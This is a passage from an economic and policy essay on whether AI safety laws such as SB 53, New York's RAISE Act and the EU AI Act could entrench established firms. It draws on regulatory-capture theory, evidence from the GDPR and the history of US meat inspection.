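The executive's interest makes his warning weak evidence of danger, but it does not make it evidence of safety. The warning would lower your estimate below 10% only if he were more likely to give it when the danger was not real. This could happen if, for instance, executives who knew of a real danger kept quiet to avoid lawsuits. A critic who treats the warning as a reason for calm has to argue for something like this, and pointing out that the executive owns shares is not enough. A reassurance from someone like Huang also moves the estimate a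 little, to 8% with the numbers in the table.

The last row of the table shows why news of a resignation can be weak evidence of danger. Coxon became news because he resigned, and if he had stayed, the newspapers would have reported on whoever did leave. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning publicly if there is no danger and a 5 in 1,000 chance if there is. The ratio is still five to one for each person. But the chance that at least one of them resigns is 86% if there is no danger and close to 100% if there is, so the news that somebody has resigned raises your estimate of the probability of danger only to about 11%.

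The number of resignations is much more informative. With these figures, you would expect about two if there were no danger and about ten if there were. But ten colleagues who had read the same essays and persuaded one another to leave should count for less than ten people who had reached the same conclusion independently.

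## How safety rules could protect established firms: the economic theory

An engineer who resigns over the dangers of AI may be honest and right about them, but the law she asks for may still ruin her old employer's competitors. Economists have studied how regulation can hurt a firm's competitors since the 1970s, mostly in industries such as oil, haulage and airlines. Free-market critics of AI safety take their arguments from that work.

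### Industries that want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can compel people, which no company can do. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: cash, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products (butter producers wanted margarine suppressed) and fixed prices.

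Stigler thought that firms usually gained more from limits on competitors than from cash. When he wrote, the United States had quotas on oil imports, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. Refiners could have asked for a subsidy instead, but a subsidy would have attracted new refiners who claimed a share of it. Stigler said voters would have rejected the quotas in a referendum, but such policies aren't decided that way. Each refiner gains enough from quotas to hire a lobbyist, while the loss is spread across so many motorists that none has much reason to study the question.

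Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways. States allowed heavier four-wheel trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the average rail journey was long (so that trucks competed less with trains), and where the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states. The road result fits a public purpose as well as a private one, since heavy trucks break up bad roads. Texas and Louisiana offer clearer evidence of a private purpose, because their limits depended on how many railway stations a truck served, which does not affect how much it damages the road. The limit was 7,000 pounds of cargo for a truck that served two or more stations and 14,000 pounds for a truck that served only one.

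Stigler also saw that politics gives small firms more influence than they have in the market. The smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest received 3.8%. His theory that industries capture their regulators therefore does not always imply that the largest firm benefits most.

Later writers have softened the theory. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", which is now widely associated with him. An anniversary essay in ProMarket praises the article but says its most famous line overclaims. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, takes a less absolute view, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, as when a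 drug company must pay for trials that a small inventor cannot afford. If AI rules are like that, they could entrench established firms, as the critics argue, and still be worth having.

### Raising rivals' costs

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained when a company gains from a cost that it also has to pay. They began with the older tactic of selling below cost to drive a competitor out, which is expensive because the large firm loses money on more sales than the competitor does. Raising the competitor's costs can be profitable at once, even if the competitor stays in business, because a firm with higher costs produces less. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which might exclude rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

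In their model, one dominant firm competes with a fringe of small ones. The strategy is profitable if it raises the price by more than it raises the dominant firm's average cost, with that firm's output unchanged. In a hypothetical example, a unit of AI service sells for $10, and a new safety check adds 5 cents to the dominant firm's cost per unit and $1 to everyone else's. The small firms cut back and the price rises to $10.40, so the dominant firm earns 35 cents more on each unit. But if customers would give up the service rather than pay more, the price hardly rises and the dominant firm is left with higher costs.

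Salop and Scheffman add that consumers may gain even at a higher price if the measure makes the product more attractive. A hospital, for example, might pay more for a tested AI system. Their economic model also leaves out bystanders, who would be most of the victims of an AI catastrophe. So a rule can raise rivals' costs and still do the public more good than harm.

One of their examples is a trade union's industry-wide wage contract in American coal mining. According to the economist Oliver Williamson, the contract cost small mines more than large ones, because the large mines used more machinery and less labour. The miners wanted higher pay, and the large mines could gain by agreeing to it.

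### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gave such coincidences of interest their usual name. In 1976 Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He recalls that many of them already knew it, and that some of the companies they regulated were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. He compared the companies' position to that of bootleggers under laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they disapprove of drinking, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like them because they close the legal competition for a day.

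The Baptists and the bootleggers need not meet or like each other. The Baptists make the law respectable, and the bootleggers have money to spend on politicians.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. It grants that many advocates are sincere. It argues that the companies have an unusually strong reason to want protection from competition, because five or six of them have held the lead at the frontier, another ten are close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. The companies also know far more about their models than legislators do, and they already pay for lobbyists, while the founders of future companies have none.

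All this is evidence of motive and opportunity. A less sinister reason for a company to help write rules, according to the institute, is that it expects worse ones if it stays away. A company might then support a mild bill even though it would prefer no bill. Its support shows that it prefers the bill to the likely alternative, but not that the bill will make it money.

Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of alliance. Susan Dudley, a former federal regulatory official, finds in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that the pattern also fits a deregulatory period, though different moral arguments win. In AI, a large company that wants no rules could benefit from moral arguments about the freedom of small inventors.

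### Licences and cartels

The most direct way to control entry into a business is to require a licence. Stigler cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept out new airlines, and the agency that insured bank deposits, which had used its power over new banks to cut their rate of entry by 60%. The number of licensed interstate truckers fell for decades, even though their freight grew enormously and more than 5,000 applicants a year applied to join them.

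An AI licence would require a company to get permission before training or releasing a model. For a new company running on investors' money, the wait costs more than the fee. If it has 18 months of cash and the regulator takes six months to decide, it spends a third of that cash waiting. The regulator also needs a standard for refusing licences. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that there is little agreement on which harms AI regulation should address. Without a clear standard, officials have to rely on their own judgement, and the companies they already know are best placed to influence it.

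Pacing raises a different worry because it would involve competitors agreeing with one another. The American Conservative compares it to the National Recovery Administration, which let American industries form cartels during the Depression. The magazine traces that policy to General Electric's president, Gerard Swope, whose plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. It also cites railway cartels, which lobbied for a law requiring every railway to publish its rates so that members could catch anyone secretly giving discounts. Evaluators with permanent desks inside every AI company could catch companies breaking a pacing agreement in much the same way.

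A joint slowdown would benefit the companies because they lose money on the race. Each spends heavily on training for fear that the others will overtake it, and if they all slowed down together, each could spend less without falling behind.

American courts and antitrust officials are suspicious of such agreements even when the reasons are good. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, though Congress can decide that it is. Companies can also lobby Congress for a slowdown that would hurt their rivals, since the courts generally protect lobbying from antitrust claims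 whatever its motive.

This explains why Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Sharing information can also make safety research cheaper, because developers need not repeat each other's work. Ball (2025) suggests in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a public or private intermediary could pass information between developers without the antitrust risk.

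Pacing would work poorly as a cartel, though, if only the leading companies slowed down, because those behind them would catch up. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a six-month pause by the leaders could wipe out their advantage. The leaders would profit only if the agreement, or a law, also held back companies outside it. The American Conservative expects this to happen, and notes that an agreement with China would restrain the cheap Chinese models as well. Whether the suspicion is justified therefore depends on what the waiver covers and which companies the slowdown binds. A waiver for comparing test results is far from a cartel, but one that let companies discuss release dates or prices would be close to it.

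### The price of an audit

How much a rule protects large firms depends a good deal on how it divides costs among firms of different sizes. The figures below, which are invented, compare a yearly audit that costs every company $5 million, the same audit required only of companies with revenue above $500 million, and a charge of 0.5% of sales.

| Yearly revenue | Audit for everyone | Audit above the threshold | Charge on sales |
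| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | $5 million (25%) | nothing | $100,000 (0.5%) |
| $600 million | $5 million (0.8%) | $5 million (0.8%) | $3 million (0.5%) |
| $10 billion | $5 million (0.05%) | $5 million (0.05%) | $50 million (0.5%) |

The threshold exempts the smallest company, which the audit would probably close otherwise. The company with $600 million in revenue still pays about 17 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant, but few companies would close over a cost of 0.8% of revenue. A company just below the threshold would owe $5 million if it earned one more dollar, so it might stay small for a while or sell itself to a larger firm.

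Unlike the check in the $10 example, a yearly audit costs the same however many customers a company has, so it gives the small firms that survive no reason to produce less. In Salop and Scheffman's model, it would help the dominant firm only by driving some rivals out or stopping others from starting, whereas a check on every new customer would help the dominant firm even if no rival closed.

Erick Erickson complains in a Townhall column that Amodei's September essay asked for audits and never mentioned product liability, which "scales with what a product does". Erickson says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote almost all of the column. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly for relying on the general law of harm, contract and fraud. He argues that statutes written for one technology entrench incumbents, because well-organised companies shape them and legislators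 have to guess where the technology is going.

Liability is fair to small firms if the harm they do grows with their sales, but with AI it may not. One criminal with one copy of a small company's model might do $1 billion of damage. If the company has $30 million in assets, it goes bankrupt after paying 3% of the bill, and the victims bear the rest. Knowing this, such a company, which economists call judgement-proof, has little reason to spend more on safety. The government could make it buy insurance, but if the yearly chance of the disaster is one in 1,000, a fair premium is $1 million. That is 5% of revenue for the company with $20 million and 0.01% for the one with $10 billion. Liability burdens small firms less than an audit does partly because they cannot pay for the worst harm they might do. It is also little use against a catastrophe, because a court can act only after the damage.

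### What a threshold leaves unsolved

A threshold exempts a small company from the law, but its customers can still demand what the law requires of larger firms. A bank that buys an audited model from OpenAI may ask a start-up for the same audit, and so may an insurer. The start-up would then pay 25% of its revenue for an audit that the law does not require it to have.

Safety rules can also shift costs down the supply chain. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) used game theory to study a company that develops a base model and another that adapts it for a particular use. They found that badly designed safety minimums can make AI less safe overall, because the base developer does less safety work and relies on what the law demands of the downstream company. If the downstream company is small, the rule has added to a small firm's costs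 without making anyone safer. Better-designed rules in the same model improved safety and left both companies better off.

Thresholds in computing power have a different problem. Ball points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover a far wider range of models, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost $12.5 million in six years, and the law would still treat whoever paid for it as one of the largest developers. A threshold can also miss dangerous models. Ball says many older thresholds failed to cover the first reasoning models because developers had improved those models through extra training after the main run. He would regulate companies instead of models, which solves much of this but leaves lawmakers to decide which companies to cover.

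A threshold does not help if even the largest developers cannot perform a duty. The developer of an open-weight model often cannot see who uses it or stop them from removing its safeguards. If a law requires developers to guarantee their safeguards after release, it in effect bans open-weight models above the threshold, even those from a company like Meta that can afford any number of audits.

Such a rule would help companies that sell closed models, but it might also be the right rule if a model could do enough damage in the wrong hands. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks, and said that this could change. Judging whether the rule is protectionist therefore requires knowing how dangerous the model is, which can't be determined from the economic theory.

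### Capture that weakens the rules

Stigler's theory is mostly about industries that want rules. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that scholars had applied it too freely and had often inferred capture just because a company gained. They argued that anyone alleging capture should first say what the public interest requires. The person should then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

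Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new kind. Under weak capture, the industry has made the rules worse, but the public is still better off with them than without them. A safety law with a loophole for OpenAI could be weakly captured, and repealing it would then leave the public worse off. They used the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry weakens regulation.

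Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how companies can avoid regulation without lobbying. They examine techniques that companies present as protecting privacy or reducing bias, such as federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' devices. Companies can use these techniques to argue that existing law does not cover what they do with data. A technique may protect privacy and also help the company using it avoid regulation.

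Some defenders of AI rules say that claims of regulatory capture can themselves be a lobbying tactic, which they call reverse regulatory capture. A company that opposes a rule tells the public that the rule would serve big companies, and people who distrust big companies are the most likely to believe it. The claim may still be true, and readers can check it against the text of the bill.

The free-market argument also tends to assume that AI would stay competitive if the government left it alone. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, doubted this. Training a leading model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs very little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Suppose training costs $1 billion. A firm with 100 million customers spends $10 per customer on training, while a firm with 1 million spends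 $1,000. A $5 million audit adds 5 cents per customer for the larger firm and $5 for the smaller one. In this invented example, training a frontier model is 200 times as large a barrier to entry as the audit.

Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. They recommended strong competition policy and, for the leading models, regulation like that of a public utility. They also warned that concentration could increase regulatory capture, since a dominant firm has more to spend on politics. No such monopoly has emerged, and the R Street Institute's figures on prices and rivals are evidence against any simple version of the forecast. But Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, where a fixed audit without a threshold would do the most harm.

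### Remedies

*AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) is the fullest academic treatment of capture in this field. Metcalf argues for caution because AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, and describes the injustices that captured rules would probably cause. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper, AI is especially exposed because the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few large firms hold most of the power. Complexity makes officials depend on the companies for advice, high stakes make it hard to oppose anything labelled "safety", and a few firms can organise more easily than many. Metcalf also reviews several proposed remedies and, according to the same summary, finds them insufficient or not well enough worked out.

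Nuclear power and aviation share those features, though, and few people want either unregulated. Metcalf's reasons show that capture is likely enough to guard against. Whether a captured rule would be worse than none depends on how large a danger the rule is meant to reduce.

One proposed remedy is to make regulators compete. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. (Jack Clark works at Anthropic.) Under Ball's voluntary version, companies that accept a government-approved private overseer gain protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models. The R Street Institute also prefers private governance, and cites credit-rating agencies as evidence that concern for reputation can keep private overseers honest. The agencies are weak evidence for this, because the banks that sold mortgage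 securities chose and paid the firms that rated them, and many securities with the highest rating failed in 2008. A private AI regulator would face the same temptation to please the companies it oversees unless the government or another party chose it for them.

### How to tell the two kinds of rule apart

A rule meant to shut out rivals may have the same title and supporters as one meant to protect the public, but the details of the two rules should differ.

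| | Meant to exclude rivals | Meant to protect the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is exempt? | Established firms, for example through a clause that spares existing models | Firms whose models can do little harm |
| Who bears the cost? | Newcomers, out of proportion to the danger they pose | Whoever creates the danger |
| Who writes and enforces it? | The largest firms, or people who depend on them | People who can refuse the largest firms |
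| Do the largest firms support its strictest clauses? | Yes | No, they try to weaken or remove them |

An exemption for small firms counts against the exclusion theory, but not decisively. In Stigler's example, small refiners won large quotas through political strength, and start-ups may win exemptions in the same way. An exemption for small firms also doesn't help the main rival if that rival is another large firm, as Meta is to Anthropic.

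The cost test works best when applied to individual clauses. The Texas weight limit failed it because the limit's strictness depended on competition with the railways rather than damage to the roads. A similar clause in an AI law would put heavier duties on an open-weight model than on a closed one that was equally dangerous in use. A clause would pass if it put heavier duties on the open model because users really could remove its safeguards.

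Dependence is harder to judge because officials need technical advice, and most of the experts have worked for the companies or taken money from the same donors. An evaluator's past employers and funders matter less than whether the evaluator can publish a bad result and keep the job.

Of the four tests, the companies' own support is the easiest to check, because lobbying leaves a record in letters and amendments. But a company may praise a bill in public after its lobbyists have removed the part that would have cost it money, so it is more useful to compare the first draft with what the company asked for before the vote. The exclusion theory would look strong if the largest companies fought to keep the licence, the liability and the heaviest fines. If they fought to remove them, the evidence would suggest corrosive capture, whose main victims would not be small firms.

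## What past and present regulation has done to competition

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable on 25 May 2018, has given economists their one good chance to watch a large technology law take effect. It restricts what companies may do with personal data, gives people the right to see and erase the data held about them, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. It applies to a two-person business as well as to Google, so if uniform rules favour large firms, the effect should be visible here.

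### Websites and their suppliers

A typical news website relies on other companies to sell its advertising, count its visitors and host its videos. These suppliers handle visitors' data, so under the GDPR each one became a legal risk to the website. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 websites through a connection that appeared to be in France. The average site used 14.5 suppliers just before the GDPR's compliance deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of 15%. About three quarters of the fall came within a couple of days of the deadline.

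The websites mostly kept their big suppliers. Johnson and colleagues measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. Two firms with half the market each give 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The index rose 17% for all suppliers, from 146 to 171, and 25% for advertising suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among suppliers that Google and Facebook did not own, concentration fell slightly.

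By the end of 2018 the average site was using as many suppliers as before, and overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, though advertising was still 6% more concentrated. Website owners may have relaxed when they saw that nobody was enforcing the law, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Or the use of suppliers may have been growing anyway, which would have hidden a lasting effect. Johnson and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no comparison group. The GDPR also covers foreign sites that serve Europeans, and some sites changed their practices for everyone, so no group of sites was clearly unaffected. The evidence that the law caused the change is its timing, which is convincing for the first week but much less convincing for December.

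Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR deadline to six months after it, to allow for earlier trends. Google lost business, but proportionally less than its competitors, so its share across all its services rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. It gained 1.4 points from 39% in analytics (counting and studying visitors) and lost about a point in video players. Overall concentration rose by only 1.7%.

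In percentage terms, that is about a tenth of the effect that Johnson and colleagues found, but in points the two results are not far apart. Most of the percentage gap comes from how the two teams counted Google. Peukert and colleagues added all its services together, so their index started at 951 and rose by 16 points. Johnson and colleagues treated the services as separate suppliers, so theirs started at 146 and rose by 25 points.

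Peukert and colleagues also checked a group of pirate websites, which have little reason to obey privacy law, and found no significant change there. This supports the idea that the GDPR caused the changes elsewhere, though they did not claim to have proved it. They came closer than Johnson and colleagues to measuring the benefit to the public. Websites used other companies' cookies less, and the decline lasted. These small files can identify a visitor from one site to the next. Suppliers also disclosed more about what they did with data. So companies probably tracked people less, but neither team tried to estimate what that was worth.

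The most useful result for AI may be that website owners, rather than visitors, preferred the large suppliers, possibly because a large supplier looked legally safer. Concentration rose almost as much on sites without a known consent tool (16.5%) as on sites with one (19.8%), although some economists had expected large firms to gain because people would click "accept" more readily for a name they knew. The owners' preference makes it more plausible that AI start-ups will face pressure from customers even where the law exempts them.

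### The missing apps

The most alarming figures about the GDPR come from the market for phone apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by 47%. Because it is hard to predict which apps will succeed, some of the missing ones would have become popular. The number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. Using an economic model that assigned no value to privacy, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

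A group at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to keep up with recent versions of Android, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day well before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed old apps, saw no comparable fall in the number available.

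This is a serious problem for the figure on exits. Janßen and colleagues ruled out some of Google's other policy changes because of their dates, but did not address this one. They also could not use other countries as a comparison. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps made in the EU disappeared, as did between 38% and 50% of apps made in each of six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India. They took this as a sign that the GDPR had affected apps worldwide, but one would also expect it if Google had cleaned up its whole store.

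The fall in new apps is better evidence, because new apps on Apple's store also fell by about half, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already built. The survey missed developers who had left the business altogether. The GDPR therefore probably deterred some newcomers, but it likely drove out far fewer than a third of all apps. Fewer apps would not in itself mean that large app companies made more money.

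### Which firms pay most to comply

Trebbi, Simkovic and Zhang (2024) argue in *Politicians claim regulation hurts small businesses* that regulation burdens mid-sized businesses most. They were responding to promises by Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, during the 2024 presidential campaign, to cut red tape for small businesses. Their evidence comes from *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), which covers regulation of every kind, from tax and mining to finance.

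They used a government database that describes what people in each occupation do to estimate how much of each job consists of complying with rules. Compliance takes up most of a compliance officer's day and some of a nurse practitioner's. They combined these estimates with wage data on about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly they defined the term.

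The share of wages spent on compliance was highest in firms with about 500 employees, where it was 47% above the share in the smallest firms and 18% above the share in the largest. If the smallest firms spend 1%, firms with 500 employees spend 1.47% and the largest spend about 1.25%. On this measure, the largest firms carry a heavier burden than the smallest, contrary to the usual argument about fixed costs.

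Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to exemptions that small firms lose as they grow. Above 500 employees, firms save money by spreading fixed costs over more employees and giving compliance work to specialists. The pattern holds among firms in the same industry and the same state, and within individual firms as they change size. Trebbi and colleagues also found no evidence that inspectors are more lenient with firms of a particular size.

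But the study counted only wages and equipment in existing firms. It left out outside lawyers and the one-off cost of learning the rules, which may matter most to a founder with three employees, and its method could not detect businesses that never opened. It also deliberately excluded the benefits of regulation. For AI, the result suggests looking most closely at companies just above a threshold, which have lost the exemption but are not yet large enough to spread the cost of compliance.

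### The meat packers and the law of 1906

The critics' favourite historical example is American meat inspection. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) described filth and disease in the Chicago packing houses. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two men he trusted to investigate, followed by experts from the Department of Agriculture. According to *The New Atlantis*, the packers had tried to clean up in the meantime, but the investigators still confirmed Sinclair's findings. Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act within months.

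The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the large meatpackers had wanted federal inspection all along. European governments had restricted American meat in the 1880s, citing disease, and a federal stamp would reassure foreign buyers. Inspection would also impose on small packers the costs that the large exporters already bore.

J. Ogden Armour, who owned one of the biggest packing firms, made a similar point at the time. In a Saturday Evening Post article quoted in Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, he wrote that trying to evade government inspection would be "from the purely commercial viewpoint, suicidal". He added that self-interest also stopped packers from buying meat from smaller plants that weren't government-inspected. So his suppliers also had to meet his customers' expectations, much as the fear of fines led websites to choose Google.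 But Armour was defending his industry during a scandal, and he had good reason to claim he had always favoured inspection.

The first version of the bill, by Senator Albert Beveridge, would have made the packers pay for the inspectors and print the date of packing on every can. The packers fought both provisions and won, so the Treasury paid for the inspectors and the cans carried no date. Congress also argued over whether the packers could challenge inspectors' orders in court (Legal History Blog, 2018). Newman, an economist at the University of Tampa, calls the packers' efforts defensive lobbying. In his account, they faced threatening proposals that others had made and got them amended until the law benefited them.

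Newman also says that inspection led to mergers and higher prices, hurting consumers and marginal firms, but this is harder to show. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1992) examines the earlier inspection law of 1891. By then the Chicago firms were already displacing local slaughterhouses with cheap refrigerated beef, so at least some of the consolidation would have happened anyway. The local slaughterhouses and the farmers who sold cattle to Chicago were also pressing Congress to act, and their complaints helped produce the antitrust law of 1890 as well. In a paper that the Legal History Blog describes, Newman disagrees with Kolko on this point and treats the Chicago packers as one interest among many.

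Consumers gained inspection of animals before slaughter, inspection of the meat afterwards, and new labelling rules. The number of illnesses this prevented is unknown, because the United States had no national count of food poisoning in 1906. But investigators had seen the dirt themselves, and shoppers could not detect it by looking at the meat. Inspection gave the packers a government stamp at taxpayers' expense, but it also made meat safer, so objecting to the stamp does not justify going back to the meat of 1905. A better objection would be that Congress should have kept the requirement to date cans.

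The Act also had something like a threshold, since it covered only meat sold across state lines or abroad. Butchers who sold only within their own state did not need a federal inspector, which left their customers without that protection. Congress did not close most of this gap until 1967.

### What the AI laws require

Whether an AI safety law is likely to entrench large firms depends first on whom it covers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows it closely. The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. All three laws use the number of arithmetic operations in training as a measure of a model's size.

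| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same two thresholds | Anyone who supplies such a model in the EU; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
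| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours and registration with a new state office | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data; above 10²⁵, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
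| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What smaller firms owe | Below 10²⁶, nothing; above it but under $500 million, a simpler report on each model, and incident reports | Much the same as in California | The same basic duties, with simpler ways of complying; fewer documents for open models below 10²⁵ |

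The American thresholds are very high. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. At that rate, reaching the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million hours of chip time, or about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Newer chips lower the cost, but a very small start-up will not reach the threshold without intending to.

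These laws also address part of David Sacks's concern about the many small companies that adapt other people's models. In California, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as a new supplier only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Most businesses that customise an open-weight model will use far less than that.

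None of the three laws requires a licence. California makes a large developer disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but does not require it to use any. Judged by their text, the two American laws look little like the quotas and entry controls that George Stigler described, and more like the meat law, though without its inspectors.

Europe's rules are more likely than California's to cause the trouble that free-market critics predict. The threshold for the heavier duties is a tenth of California's, or a training run of about $14 million at the same prices, and no revenue test exempts a young company that crosses it. The maximum fine is also a larger share of revenue for small companies. A developer with revenue of €10 billion risks up to €300 million, or 3% of its revenue, while one with €50 million risks up to €15 million, or 30%. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a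 small firm is unlikely to face the maximum for a minor fault, but an investor may still worry about it. California's maximum fine is trivial for every company it covers, at 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion.

### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of what AI rules cost are for a different part of the EU's law, which covers "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts job applications. In 2021 the European Commission put the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to have it checked, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes much technology regulation, used figures from the Commission's supporting study to predict that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre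 for European Policy Studies, which had led that study, objected that the prediction misused their numbers. The Commission was arguing for its own bill and the think tank against it, and both made their estimates before anyone had complied with the rules.

Only a rough calculation is possible for the frontier rules. If a company needs 20 people to write the framework, prepare the reports and watch for incidents, and each costs $400,000 a year, it will spend $8 million a year. That is 1.6% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million and 0.08% for one with $10 billion, so the smaller company pays proportionally more, as the findings of Trebbi and colleagues would suggest. But $8 million is only about 6% of the cost of the $140 million training run that brought the company under the law. The same team would cost more than half as much as a training run that just meets the European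 threshold.

The cost of the law is probably lower, because the largest developers were publishing safety frameworks before they were required to. If a company would have employed 15 of those 20 people anyway, only the other five are a cost of the law. The law therefore adds more to the costs of a newcomer that had no such team than to Anthropic's, even if the two companies are the same size.

### What anyone can observe so far

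It is too early to say whether any of these laws has changed competition. California's has applied only since January 2026, New York's has yet to start, and the Commission could not fine a supplier of general-purpose models until August 2026. Economists needed years to work out what the GDPR did in its first few months, even with tens of thousands of websites and millions of apps to study. Only a few companies exceed both American thresholds, so researchers will have far fewer cases to study.

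Researchers will also face a problem that every study of the GDPR faced: they cannot compare companies under the law with similar ones outside it, because almost every frontier developer does business in California and in Europe. They could instead look for companies that hold their revenue just below $500 million, or that sell themselves to a larger firm before reaching that threshold. The GDPR studies suggest checking customers' contracts too. If customers demand from small developers the documents that California requires only of large ones, this would show up in contracts sooner than in bankruptcies.

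Some companies have withheld products from Europe. In 2024 Meta held back open-weight models that could process images, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation. The licences for its later Llama models still did not let people and companies based in the EU use the versions that work with images. The immediate dispute was over training on Europeans' data, so the case concerns the GDPR at least as much as AI safety law. It also fits the entrenchment claim poorly, because one of the world's largest companies withheld its own models and left smaller European developers with one fewer competitor, though European businesses that wanted to build on those models were worse off.

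The gap between open-weight and closed models is the most useful figure to watch, because people fear that safety rules will hurt open developers most. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months, and Mozilla's estimate for September 2026 was a little over four. The methods differ, so the rise from three months to four means little. If the laws had begun to severely damage open-weight development, the gap would probably be clearly widening by now, and these figures don't show that.

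That is weak evidence in the laws' favour, since they have hardly begun to bind open-weight developers. Training DeepSeek's V3, released at the end of 2024, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations on the company's published figures, about a thirtieth of the Californian threshold and a third of the threshold for Europe's heavier duties. Many of the strongest open models also come from Chinese companies, and California would have trouble collecting fines from them. If the gap does widen in 2027, American limits on selling advanced chips to China may be a bigger cause than SB 53.

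## What AI companies have asked for and what they have opposed

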